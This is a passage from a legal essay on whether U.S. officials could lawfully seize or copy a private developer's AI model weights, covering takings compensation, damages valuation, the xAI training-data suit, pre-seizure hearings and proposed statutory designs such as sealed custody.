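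The appeals court reversed. Interpreting the leasing laws was part of the officials' job, so the government was responsible for their decision even if they got the law wrong. For this purpose, conduct is unauthorized only if Congress has explicitly prohibited it or it falls outside the officials' normal duties. The court added that an owner whose property the government takes illegally has suffered two wrongs, and may either sue for compensation or challenge the illegality.

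In 2024 the same court applied this to a much bolder use of power in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had barred landlords nationwide from evicting tenants for unpaid rent during the pandemic. The Supreme Court thought it "virtually certain" that the agency had exceeded its authority. The government had defended the moratorium for months, but when landlords sued for compensation, it argued that it owed them nothing because the CDC had lacked authority. Two of the three judges refused to let officials occupy property, resist the owner's lawsuits and then avoid paying because they "had no business being there in the first place". The CDC had tried in good faith to carry out a public health statute, and Congress had extended the moratorium by a month.

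Judge Timothy Dyk dissented. He found no earlier case in which the Supreme Court or his own court had made the government pay when an agency exceeded its statutory powers. He feared that the ruling could cost $50 billion. He also pointed out that these landlords had never asked for an injunction, which he considered the proper remedy.

Poist (2025), in *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win*, reports that the full court voted 7-3 not to rehear the case and that the government missed its November 2025 deadline for going to the Supreme Court. More than five years after the moratorium began, the case was due to return to the trial court to decide how much each landlord should get.

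How much *Darby* would help a developer depends on why officials thought they could take the weights. The developer has a fairly good claim if defense officials misread the Defense Production Act in good faith, but a much weaker one if the President relied only on his general powers, as Truman did, because then nobody was trying to carry out a statute. Even under *Darby*, the steel companies might have lost a claim for compensation, since Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes in 1947. The *Darby* majority noted that the steel case had left the question of compensation open.

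The developer's best argument for an injunction is that the officials had no authority at all, but to get money it has to show that their conduct was authorized in *Del-Rio*'s sense. It can reconcile the two positions by arguing that the officials broke the law while doing their ordinary jobs, but that gives up part of its argument for the injunction.

The government has the opposite problem. If its lawyers oppose an injunction by arguing that the developer can be compensated later, the developer should ask the judge to require them to say whether they accept that the seizure was authorized for purposes of payment. A promise not to contest the claims court's jurisdiction, like the one the government made in 1952, isn't enough, because the parties cannot give a federal court jurisdiction that Congress has withheld, and the government could still argue that it owed nothing.

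### Where a developer could sue for money

A takings claim would normally go to the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act, which lets people sue the United States for money on claims based on the Constitution, a federal statute or a contract. That court could award the developer compensation but could not order officials to delete anything because, as it has acknowledged, it "has no general power to provide equitable relief". The developer would need to seek a deletion order from a district court.

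The developer probably couldn't sue for compensation while its suit over deletion was pending. According to Midpage's summary of *Ministerio Roca Solida v. United States*, a federal statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim while a related suit is pending in another court. Courts have allowed both suits when the owner filed in the claims court first, but a developer trying to stop officials from copying its weights would be unlikely to file there first. It would have to finish the deletion case and then sue for money, within six years of the taking. That also means the takings claim could not keep the district court case from becoming moot.

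A developer could seek damages in a district court under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The Act makes the United States liable for wrongs by its employees if a private person would be liable for the same conduct under state law, which usually covers misappropriating trade secrets. The developer must first present its claim to the agency and may have to wait six months for an answer. The Act does not cover officials' exercise of discretion, so the government would then argue that the seizure was a policy judgment. The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar defense in *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), after the FDA had posted a drug maker's secrets on its website. Officials have no discretion to do what the law forbids, and a developer could argue that this rules out the defense for an unauthorized seizure. In wartime the government might also invoke an exception for combatant activities,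 though copying files in a California office probably would not count as combat.

Patent owners are better off. In June 1910, five months before *Hooe*, Congress passed an act that let them recover reasonable compensation when the government used their inventions without a license. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Cramp & Sons Co. v. Curtis Turbine Co.* (1918) that the act did not entitle private contractors to use patents freely in work for the government. A few months later, Congress extended the act to contractors' work. The modern version, 28 U.S.C. § 1498, also covers copyrights but not trade secrets. A developer could try claiming copyright in its weights, but American copyright protects the work of human authors, and a training run produces the weights automatically. The code that runs the model is more likely to qualify, but it is worth far less than the weights.

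The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the main federal statute on trade secrets, exempts any "otherwise lawful activity" by a government entity. An unauthorized seizure isn't lawful, so the exemption may not cover it. But people can sue the United States for money only if Congress has clearly consented, and the Act does not appear to contain that consent.

The Act is more useful against a contractor that received the weights. Contractors often have a defense that dates from *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), in which the Supreme Court protected a company that had built dikes under a valid government project. This defense is weaker if nobody validly authorized the seizure, so the illegality that hurts a developer's claim against the Treasury could help the developer recover from a contractor.

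### A laundry and a coal mine

A developer that gets past these obstacles still has to prove what it lost. Just compensation is normally the price a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller at the time of the taking. Courts measure the owner's loss, not the taker's gain, so the developer would not receive more if the copied model proved extremely useful to the military.

Owners have often failed to recover for lost business. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the government took land for a military site from owners who grew a particular quality of corn there and could not start again elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for the loss of their business.

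The Supreme Court made an exception in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The Army had taken over a laundry in Omaha from 1942 to 1946 to wash soldiers' clothes. The company had no other plant, so it lost its customers. Justice Frankfurter wrote for a majority of five that the company could recover rent for the building and any loss in the value of its delivery routes, meaning its regular customers. An owner who loses a building permanently can usually move the business, but this company had to wait for the Army to return its building.

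A developer could cite *Kimball Laundry* to show that intangible business value can be compensated. The comparison is imperfect because the laundry lost its customers when the Army occupied its only plant, whereas the developer can keep serving its customers. Justice Frankfurter also limited compensation to value that an owner could transfer to a buyer, which would probably exclude the value a developer places on controlling how people use its model.

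*United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) is closer to the steel seizure. The government took over coal mines for about five months in 1943 to prevent a strike. The American flag flew over the mines, but their managers went on running them. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken Pewee's mine, rejecting its argument that it had never really done so. A developer whose own staff kept its systems running during a seizure could rely on that ruling. But Pewee lost more than $36,000 in total and recovered only $2,241.26, the part of its operating loss that the courts attributed to the government's control.

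### Three prices for one copy

Suppose a developer spent $1 billion training a model that now brings in $1 billion a month. Officials copy it and use it for six months. A government license to use the model would have cost $100 million a year. The copy also reaches a rival, which costs the developer four months of its lead. One could estimate that last loss as follows:

lost lead = monthly revenue × profit margin × share of sales lost × months of lead lost

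If the profit margin is 50 percent and the developer loses a fifth of its sales to the rival during those months, the three methods give these results. All the figures are invented.

| Method | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | Amount spent | $1 billion |
| Lost license fees | $100 million × half a year | $50 million |
| Lost market lead | $1 billion × 50% × 20% × 4 | $400 million |

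The highest figure is twenty times the lowest. Training cost is the easiest to prove, but the developer still has the model, so awarding the full cost would compensate it for something it has not lost. License fees are a suitable measure when an agency only used the model internally. Even then they may be too low, because an ordinary license lets the developer enforce its terms and cut off access. A developer would charge much more for an unrestricted copy, if it agreed to sell one at all.

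If a rival has the copy, compensation should be based on the developer's lost lead, but this is also the easiest measure to dispute. If the developer lost 5 percent of its sales for two months, the award would be $50 million. If it lost 40 percent for six months, the award would be $1.2 billion. Each side could find an economist to support its estimate. If the agency had kept the copy to itself, the developer would have lost no sales and would receive nothing under this method. The developer may need the government's own records to show which of these happened.

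A court might award license fees for the agency's use of the weights and add the value of the lost lead to cover the rival's use. It would have to avoid counting the same loss twice, and the government would argue that lost sales are the kind of business loss *Mitchell* excluded. Justice Black's worry that the steel companies' damage would be hard to measure seems at least as reasonable here.

### xAI and the unnamed secrets

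Any valuation also requires the developer to say exactly what the secret was. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had trouble doing this when it challenged California's AB 2013. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, its size and how they cleaned it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law has no exception for trade secrets.

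xAI sued on December 29, 2025. According to Goodwin (2026), it claimed that forcing it to reveal its secrets would take them without compensation, and that the quality and uniqueness of training data are central to a model's competitive advantage. This builds on *Monsanto*. xAI asked for an injunction rather than payment, so even a well-described secret might not have got it past the rule in *Knick*.

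On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction against California's AI training data law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too abstract. The company had argued that differences between developers' datasets matter, but had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or distinctively cleaned. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing "generalizations and hypotheticals". According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but the company needed to show a likelihood. PPC Land connects that remark to xAI's separate free speech claim.

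xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its opening brief on May 15, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). In a brief supporting California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compared the required summary to an ingredient label and pointed out that developers do not have to hand over datasets or source code. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that xAI asked the appeals court on November 18 to reverse Bernal's ruling, and that the court had not published a decision by November 28.

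If officials copied a developer's weights, the developer could be much more specific than xAI was. It could identify the exact files by their hashes, list who had access to them, and show the judge under seal how the model differed from its competitors. Know-how would be harder to describe. A claim that officials had learned "how to train frontier models" would probably fail for the same reason as xAI's, so the developer should name the training recipe or failed experiment that officials saw. Developers would be wise to prepare these descriptions before any dispute begins.

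### What money does not reach

Even a generous award goes only to the owner. If the government's copy leaks and criminals use it to attack hospitals, the developer's award would not reflect the hospitals' losses, and the hospitals would need their own claims. So would people whom officials monitor using a model that its developer would not have supplied for surveillance. Some of these people may never learn that the seizure affected them.

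Payment also does little for Congress, whose power the President has used. The Treasury usually pays takings judgments from a permanent fund that Congress created for judgments against the United States, so the agency that copied the weights may not have to spend any of its own budget. If the agency can also keep the copy, the President has in effect bought something Congress never agreed to buy, at a price set by a court.

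The rule in *Hooe* is meant to prevent this. The majority in *Darby* said the authorization requirement protects Congress's "power of the purse". But refusing to pay protects the Treasury at the owner's expense, and the officials still have the weights. Making the officials give up the copy is better for both the owner and Congress, because it costs the Treasury little and leaves Congress free to decide whether the government should have the model. Full payment to the steel companies in 1952 would have covered their losses but left Truman in possession of the mills.

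## Whether courts should act sooner or apply a stricter standard

Courts usually let the government act first and repair the damage later if the action was unlawful. But once officials have copied a developer's weights, a court may be able to repair very little. That might be a reason for courts to be tougher on the government in such cases, which they could do in three ways. They could review the seizure earlier, ideally before officials copy anything. They could require the government to prove more. Or they could read the President's powers more narrowly, so that fewer seizures would be lawful.

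The permanence of copying is a strong reason for courts to review seizures earlier. It also supports a heavier burden of proof on some questions, but it has little to do with how much power the President has.

### Permanence and presidential power

The President's power to seize something depends on the Constitution and on what Congress has enacted, and usually not on how easily a court could reverse the seizure. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that Truman had no power to seize the steel mills, even though that seizure was about as easy to reverse as a seizure can be. Later that year, in *United States v. Caltex*, the Court considered the Army's destruction of oil terminals in Manila in December 1941 to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The destruction could not be undone, but the Court accepted that the Army was entitled to carry it out and held that the government did not owe the owners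 compensation for the terminals.

The permanence of copying does matter to one argument about presidential power. In the steel case, Justice Frankfurter left open whether a President could seize property for a short period without a statute. Such a seizure would be easier to accept because Congress would make the final decision. But officials would still have any copies of the weights after the period ended, so a court that allowed a President to seize a steel mill for two weeks would have a good reason not to extend the same power to weights.

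Nobody appears to have argued that the President has less power over weights because copying them is permanent. People who want to limit the President's power over AI mostly rely on other arguments. In an excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*, Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that agencies would need new legislation before they could require approval for AI models. *The FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a single procedure for restricting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and would bind the President to it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the bill, suggests that Congress is trying to take back some control from the executive.

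### What a heavier burden of proof would change

The party that asks for a preliminary injunction normally has to justify it. A court could instead make the government justify the copying once a developer had shown that officials were planning it. It could also require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one of "more likely than not."

The best precedent for a stricter standard is *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), about New York's procedure for permanently ending parents' rights over their children. New York used the usual civil standard, so a court could end those rights if the evidence tipped only slightly against the parents. The Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence, remarking that few government actions are "both so severe and so irreversible". The usual standard divides the risk of a mistake almost equally between the two sides, and the Court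 thought that was wrong when a mistake would harm the parents so much more than the other side.

Judges are unlikely to consider a company's interest in its weights as important as a parent's interest in a child. A burden of proof also applies only to disputed facts, and the main dispute over an unauthorized seizure would probably be about the law. If no statute allows the copying, better evidence will not help the government.

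A heavier burden on the government would help the developer more on questions such as how urgently the government needs the model, how many copies exist, and who has seen them. The government has nearly all the evidence on these points, which is a good reason to put the burden on it even if the harm were easy to undo. Nobody appears to have proposed doing so for copied weights. The FRONTIER Act would do something similar for orders that suspend a model, by requiring the Commerce Secretary to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing.

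### Hearings before a seizure

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to deprive anyone of property "without due process of law". This usually means that officials must notify the owner and offer a hearing first, but there are many exceptions. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Supreme Court said that courts should weigh three things when deciding what procedure the Constitution requires:

1. how important the owner's interest is
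2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much a better one would help
3. what the better procedure would cost the government, including any harm from delay

George Eldridge lost his disability benefits before he could get a full hearing, and the wait might be more than a year. The Court found this acceptable, partly because he would receive all the missed payments if he won. A developer could use the same reasoning to argue that a later hearing is not enough, because a lost period of exclusivity cannot be restored.

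A stronger case for the developer is the Supreme Court's *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993). Hawaii police had found about 89 pounds of marijuana in Good's home. Four and a half years later, the federal government seized the house after a magistrate judge heard only the government's side. It let Good's tenants stay but collected their rent of $900 a month. The Court held that officials must give the owner notice and a hearing before seizing a house, unless there is an emergency. Because a house cannot be moved, the government would have lost very little by waiting.

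Good's loss was fairly easy to repair, since a court could have returned the house and the rent. The loss would have been permanent in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), but the Court still held that Chicago's health inspectors needed no hearing before destroying 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The storage company pointed out that the poultry would stay as it was for three months if kept cold, which left plenty of time for a hearing. The Court answered that legislatures could decide whether to provide one, and that the owner could sue for damages afterwards if the inspectors were wrong.

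The government would argue that weights are more like the car in the Supreme Court's *Culley v. Marshall* (2024) than like Good's house. Halima Culley had lent her car to her son, and the police seized it over a drug offense. The Court said that officials may seize movable property immediately if someone could otherwise remove, destroy or hide it, as long as a timely forfeiture hearing follows. Weights are computer files, so a developer that learned of a planned seizure could easily send them abroad or delete them before a hearing.

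In *Good*, the Supreme Court listed less intrusive ways to protect the government's interest, such as a restraining order against destroying the house. A judge could likewise order a developer to preserve its weights and keep them in the country until the hearing. Most developers would have strong reasons to obey, because the weights are among their most valuable assets and their executives could go to jail for contempt of court.

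The government might also cite *Hudson v. Palmer* (1984), in which a prisoner accused a guard of deliberately destroying his belongings. The Court held that the state did not have to provide a hearing beforehand if the prisoner had an adequate remedy later, because the state could not predict when a guard would break the rules. That reasoning might cover a rogue official who steals weights, but it would not cover a seizure the President ordered, because officials who have time to plan a seizure usually have time to notify a judge. A developer would also probably lack an adequate remedy later.

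### Stricter procedure for books

Courts have sometimes required stricter procedures for seizing one class of property than for seizing others. In *A Quantity of Books v. Kansas* (1964), a judge spent about 45 minutes looking at seven novels and did not hear from the distributor before the sheriff seized 1,715 copies of 31 titles as obscene. The Supreme Court ruled for the distributor. Kansas had compared the books to narcotics and gambling equipment, which officials can seize without a hearing. Justice William Brennan's leading opinion rejected the comparison because wrongly seizing a book can keep the public from reading something the Constitution protects.

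A developer might ask for similar treatment for weights. But the books got it because they were speech, and Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. A later case, *Heller v. New York* (1973), would also weaken the developer's argument. The Court let police with a judge's warrant seize one copy of a film as evidence before any hearing with both sides, as long as the cinema could get another copy and keep showing it. That does little harm with a film, but a single copy of secret weights is enough to end the developer's exclusivity.

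### The order of April 19, 2025

The Supreme Court has acted overnight to stop officials from doing something that might be impossible to undo. In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelans whom the government accused of belonging to a gang. In *A. A. R. P. v. Trump* (2025), detainees in Texas said that officials told them on April 17 that they would be removed "tonight or tomorrow". Their lawyers asked the trial judge for an emergency order at 12:34 a.m. on April 18. With no ruling by mid-afternoon, they went to the appeals court and the Supreme Court. At 12:52 a.m. Washington time on April 19, the Supreme Court ordered the government not to remove any of the detainees.

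The Court explained its reasons a month later. In another case, the government had said it could not bring back a man it had mistakenly deported to a Salvadoran prison. If it had removed the Texas detainees too, it might have argued that no American court could help them. The trial judge's silence for more than 14 hours therefore had the same effect as a refusal, so higher courts could review it. The Court also held that about 24 hours' notice, with no information about how to object, was too little. It acknowledged the government's national security interests and expressly did not decide whether the deportations were lawful. It acted early so that courts could still decide that question, and it did not change the standard for deciding it.

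In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, Alito (2025), joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that the Court had acted "literally in the middle of the night" on thin evidence, within eight hours of receiving the request and without hearing from the government. A government lawyer had told another judge that no deportations were planned for April 18 or 19. The majority replied that the government had also reserved the right to start them on April 19. Later evidence suggested that officials had driven detainees to an airport on the afternoon of April 18 before bringing them back, so a court that waited for complete evidence might have received it too late to stop deportations.

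A developer could cite this ruling to get an order before all the evidence is in, or to appeal if a trial judge does nothing. But the Court was protecting people from indefinite detention abroad, and a company's loss of exclusivity is less serious. The Court also worried about losing its power to rule, whereas a court can still rule on copied weights while officials have the copy. The developer would have to argue that courts should also protect their ability to provide a useful remedy. Even then, eight hours could be too long, because officials can copy a large model in 40 minutes.

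The table compares these cases.

| What officials did or planned | Could a court put it right later? | Cost of waiting | Did officials have to wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy poultry (1908) | Only with money | People might eat rotten food | No |
| Take 31 titles from a book distributor (1964) | Mostly | Sales would continue for a while | Yes |
| Stop disability payments (1976) | Yes, with back pay | Payments to people who did not qualify | No |
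| Take a house (1993) | Mostly | Very little | Yes |
| Take a car (2024) | Mostly | The car might disappear | No |
| Deport detainees (2025) | Perhaps not | A short delay to a security policy | Yes |

How much a delay would harm the government predicts the results of cases better than whether a court could undo the harm from the seizure. A developer that wants a hearing before the seizure therefore has to show both that copying is permanent and that waiting would do the government little harm.

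### The case against acting sooner

The government would reply that judges are badly placed to decide how long the military can wait. In *Winter* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's sonar after senior officers swore that they would interfere with training to detect submarines. The Court wrote that courts owe "great deference" to the professional judgment of military authorities about how important a military interest is. It ruled this way even while assuming that the environmental groups suing the Navy had shown irreparable harm, so *Winter* is strong authority against automatically applying tougher review when harm is permanent. The D.C. Circuit's rulings against Anthropic in 2026 showed similar deference.

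Deference makes sense when officials know more than judges, as naval officers do about how much training their crews need. But officers have no special insight into whether a statute lets them copy a company's files. The justices in the steel case also had sworn statements from defense officials about the emergency, and they still ruled against the President.

Judges also know little about AI. If officials say they need a model's weights to stop a cyberattack, a judge may have a few hours to work out whether a copy would help and whether access through the developer's servers would work just as well. A judge who doesn't understand the evidence may believe whoever sounds more confident. Appointing a neutral expert would help, but it takes time unless the court has chosen one in advance. Agencies can at least hire specialists, yet Mark and Scher worry that even agency procedures may be too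 slow for AI. This objection is weakest when the judge only has to decide whether the seizure has a legal basis.

If permanent effects entitled companies to special treatment, companies would also have a reason to claim that every rule has permanent effects. The lead in AI changes so quickly that a developer could say it would never recover from a two-week delay to a release. Legion, the software company that lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days, made a very similar claim. A developer could even object to a safety evaluation on the grounds that the evaluators would remember what they saw.

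A narrow rule would avoid most of this. It could apply only when officials obtain a copy of the weights or of secret technical files, and not to inspections, reporting duties or orders to suspend a model. Developers already accept some exposure of their know-how. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends requiring developers to give outside evaluators access to their most capable models, provided the evaluators are barred from copying, keeping or disclosing confidential information.

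### The hydrogen bomb article

The hardest objection is that delay can do permanent harm too. Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, faced this problem in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine *The Progressive* wanted to publish an article by Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews. The government said that parts of it were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and asked Warren to stop publication.

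Courts almost never allow the government to stop a publication in advance. Mark and Scher explain that the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Judge Warren doubted that the article would work as a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He granted the preliminary injunction because, although wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

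The injunction lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing much of the same information, the government dropped its case, and the magazine printed the article. The annihilation that Warren feared has not happened. That is a reason to examine such claims closely, though it does not prove the risk was negligible. The case also shows the limits of a stricter standard, because Warren applied one of the strictest in American law and still granted the injunction.

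When officials want to copy weights, a judge who compares possible mistakes the way Warren did would count permanence against the government. In Warren's case, the government wanted to prevent a permanent step, publication, and the magazine could still publish later if it won. Copying weights is also permanent, but here the government wants to take that step, and a mistaken order to wait would usually delay the government by a few days.

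Those days matter if a disaster happens in the meantime. A judge could estimate their cost as follows:

cost of waiting = size of the harm × chance that it happens during the wait × chance that having the weights would have prevented it

Suppose, using invented figures, that permanent copying would cause the developer a loss of 80, and that the government fears an attack that would do 10,000 in harm. The attack is certain to come within a year and is equally likely on any day, and having the weights would give the government an even chance of stopping it. If the seizure is as likely to be lawful as not, the judge can directly compare the expected harm from waiting with the developer's loss of 80.

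| Situation | Calculation | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Two-day wait, date of attack unknown | 10,000 × 2/365 × 50% | 27 |
| Thirty-day wait, date of attack unknown | 10,000 × 30/365 × 50% | 411 |
| Two-day wait, attack expected tomorrow | 10,000 × 100% × 50% | 5,000 |

In the first row, a two-day wait is worthwhile but a month's wait is not, which supports a very quick hearing more than a long and careful one. The judge should also ask what officials expect to happen before the hearing, since even the response to a terrible danger may be able to wait two days. But a large enough harm outweighs the developer's loss whatever the timing. If the harm is 1,000,000, the expected harm from a two-day wait rises to about 2,700. Warren was in that position, and a judge who hears a similar claim about AI can do little except press officials on how likely the disaster is and how the weights would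 help to prevent it.

### Designs for a rule

Congress could settle many of these questions in advance, and judges could adopt some of the same ideas in particular cases.

A rule that officials may copy nothing until a judge has heard both sides would protect the developer most. In an emergency, the government would have to wait for a hearing, which might take a few hours to arrange by video, or several days if the evidence is classified and the developer's lawyers need security clearances. The judge could order the developer to let officials use the model on the developer's servers in the meantime, but this would not help officials who need it on a classified network. The rule would also need an exception for real emergencies, like the one in *Good*, and officials would be tempted to claim one every time.

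With an automatic standstill, the developer would not have to persuade a judge within hours. In bankruptcy, for example, most creditors must stop collecting a company's debts as soon as it files, and a creditor who objects can ask the judge to lift the freeze. Congress could similarly forbid officials to copy weights until 72 hours after notifying the developer, and extend the ban until the first ruling if the developer sues. If the ban also continued through any appeal of that ruling, officials could not take advantage of a one-day stay. However, the government might lose three days even when the developer had a hopeless case, unless a judge lifted the ban sooner.

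Under sealed custody, officials could copy the weights at once but not use them. The developer's staff would encrypt the copy before it left the building, a neutral custodian would store it, and the court would hold the key. The developer could no longer defeat the seizure by deleting its files. In an emergency, the government's only delay would be the time it took to reach a judge, because the copy would already exist. But the developer would have to accept that a copy existed outside its control, and Richman's case shows that officials do not always respect a seal. Encryption protects the developer better than a promise, provided officials never have the key.

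Like copying weights, listening to a private conversation cannot be undone, but Congress lets officials wiretap in an emergency before a court approves. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the Attorney General can authorize the wiretap, and the government must then apply to a special court within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally cannot use what it heard. A similar rule for weights could let officials make a sealed copy in an emergency and require them to delete it if a judge did not approve within a few days.

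A statute could also require the government to go to court first. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and Politico published in October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

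Anthropic has an interest in such a rule, since the government had cut off access to two of its models that June. Critics quoted by Stanciuc said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. In an emergency, officials would have to prepare a petition and prove the danger while people were still using the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, called himself "viscerally angry" about the draft.

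The FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a model immediately for up to 45 days, without advance notice if the danger was too imminent to allow it. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional one. Under a compromise in Anthropic's June framework, an agency could act first against an imminent danger, but its measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) also accepts that the executive may need a temporary power to restrict models, but argues that courts should be able to review every use of it.

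These proposals all concern blocking or restricting models. The reported terms of Anthropic's draft do not address officials who copy weights. The FRONTIER Act would not stop officials from copying weights for their own use either, because it governs limits on what the developer does with the model.

| Design | Cost in a real emergency | Who has proposed something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing before copying | Hours or days, unless there is an exception | The Supreme Court requires it for houses, but apparently nobody has proposed it for weights |
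| Automatic standstill | Up to three days, unless a judge lifts it | Apparently nobody, for weights |
| Sealed custody | The time it takes to reach a judge | The judge in Richman's case used a sealed copy, but apparently nobody has proposed it for seized weights |
| Petition to a court first | The time it takes to prove the danger | Anthropic, for blocking models |

The dispute over the two bills matters less for copying than it may seem, because officials can have a dangerous model switched off without having a copy of it. If they are wrong, the developer can switch it on again, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Congress could therefore let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model first and defend the decision later, while requiring a judge's approval before anyone copies the weights.

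That would leave the rarer emergency in which officials need to run or study a model themselves and the developer refuses to help. Sealed custody seems to fit that case best, because the government could have an encrypted copy ready within the hour and would only have to convince a judge to release the key. Officials willing to break the law might ignore this rule too, but a developer's engineers could easily apply it on the spot by asking to see the judge's order before handing over an unencrypted copy.
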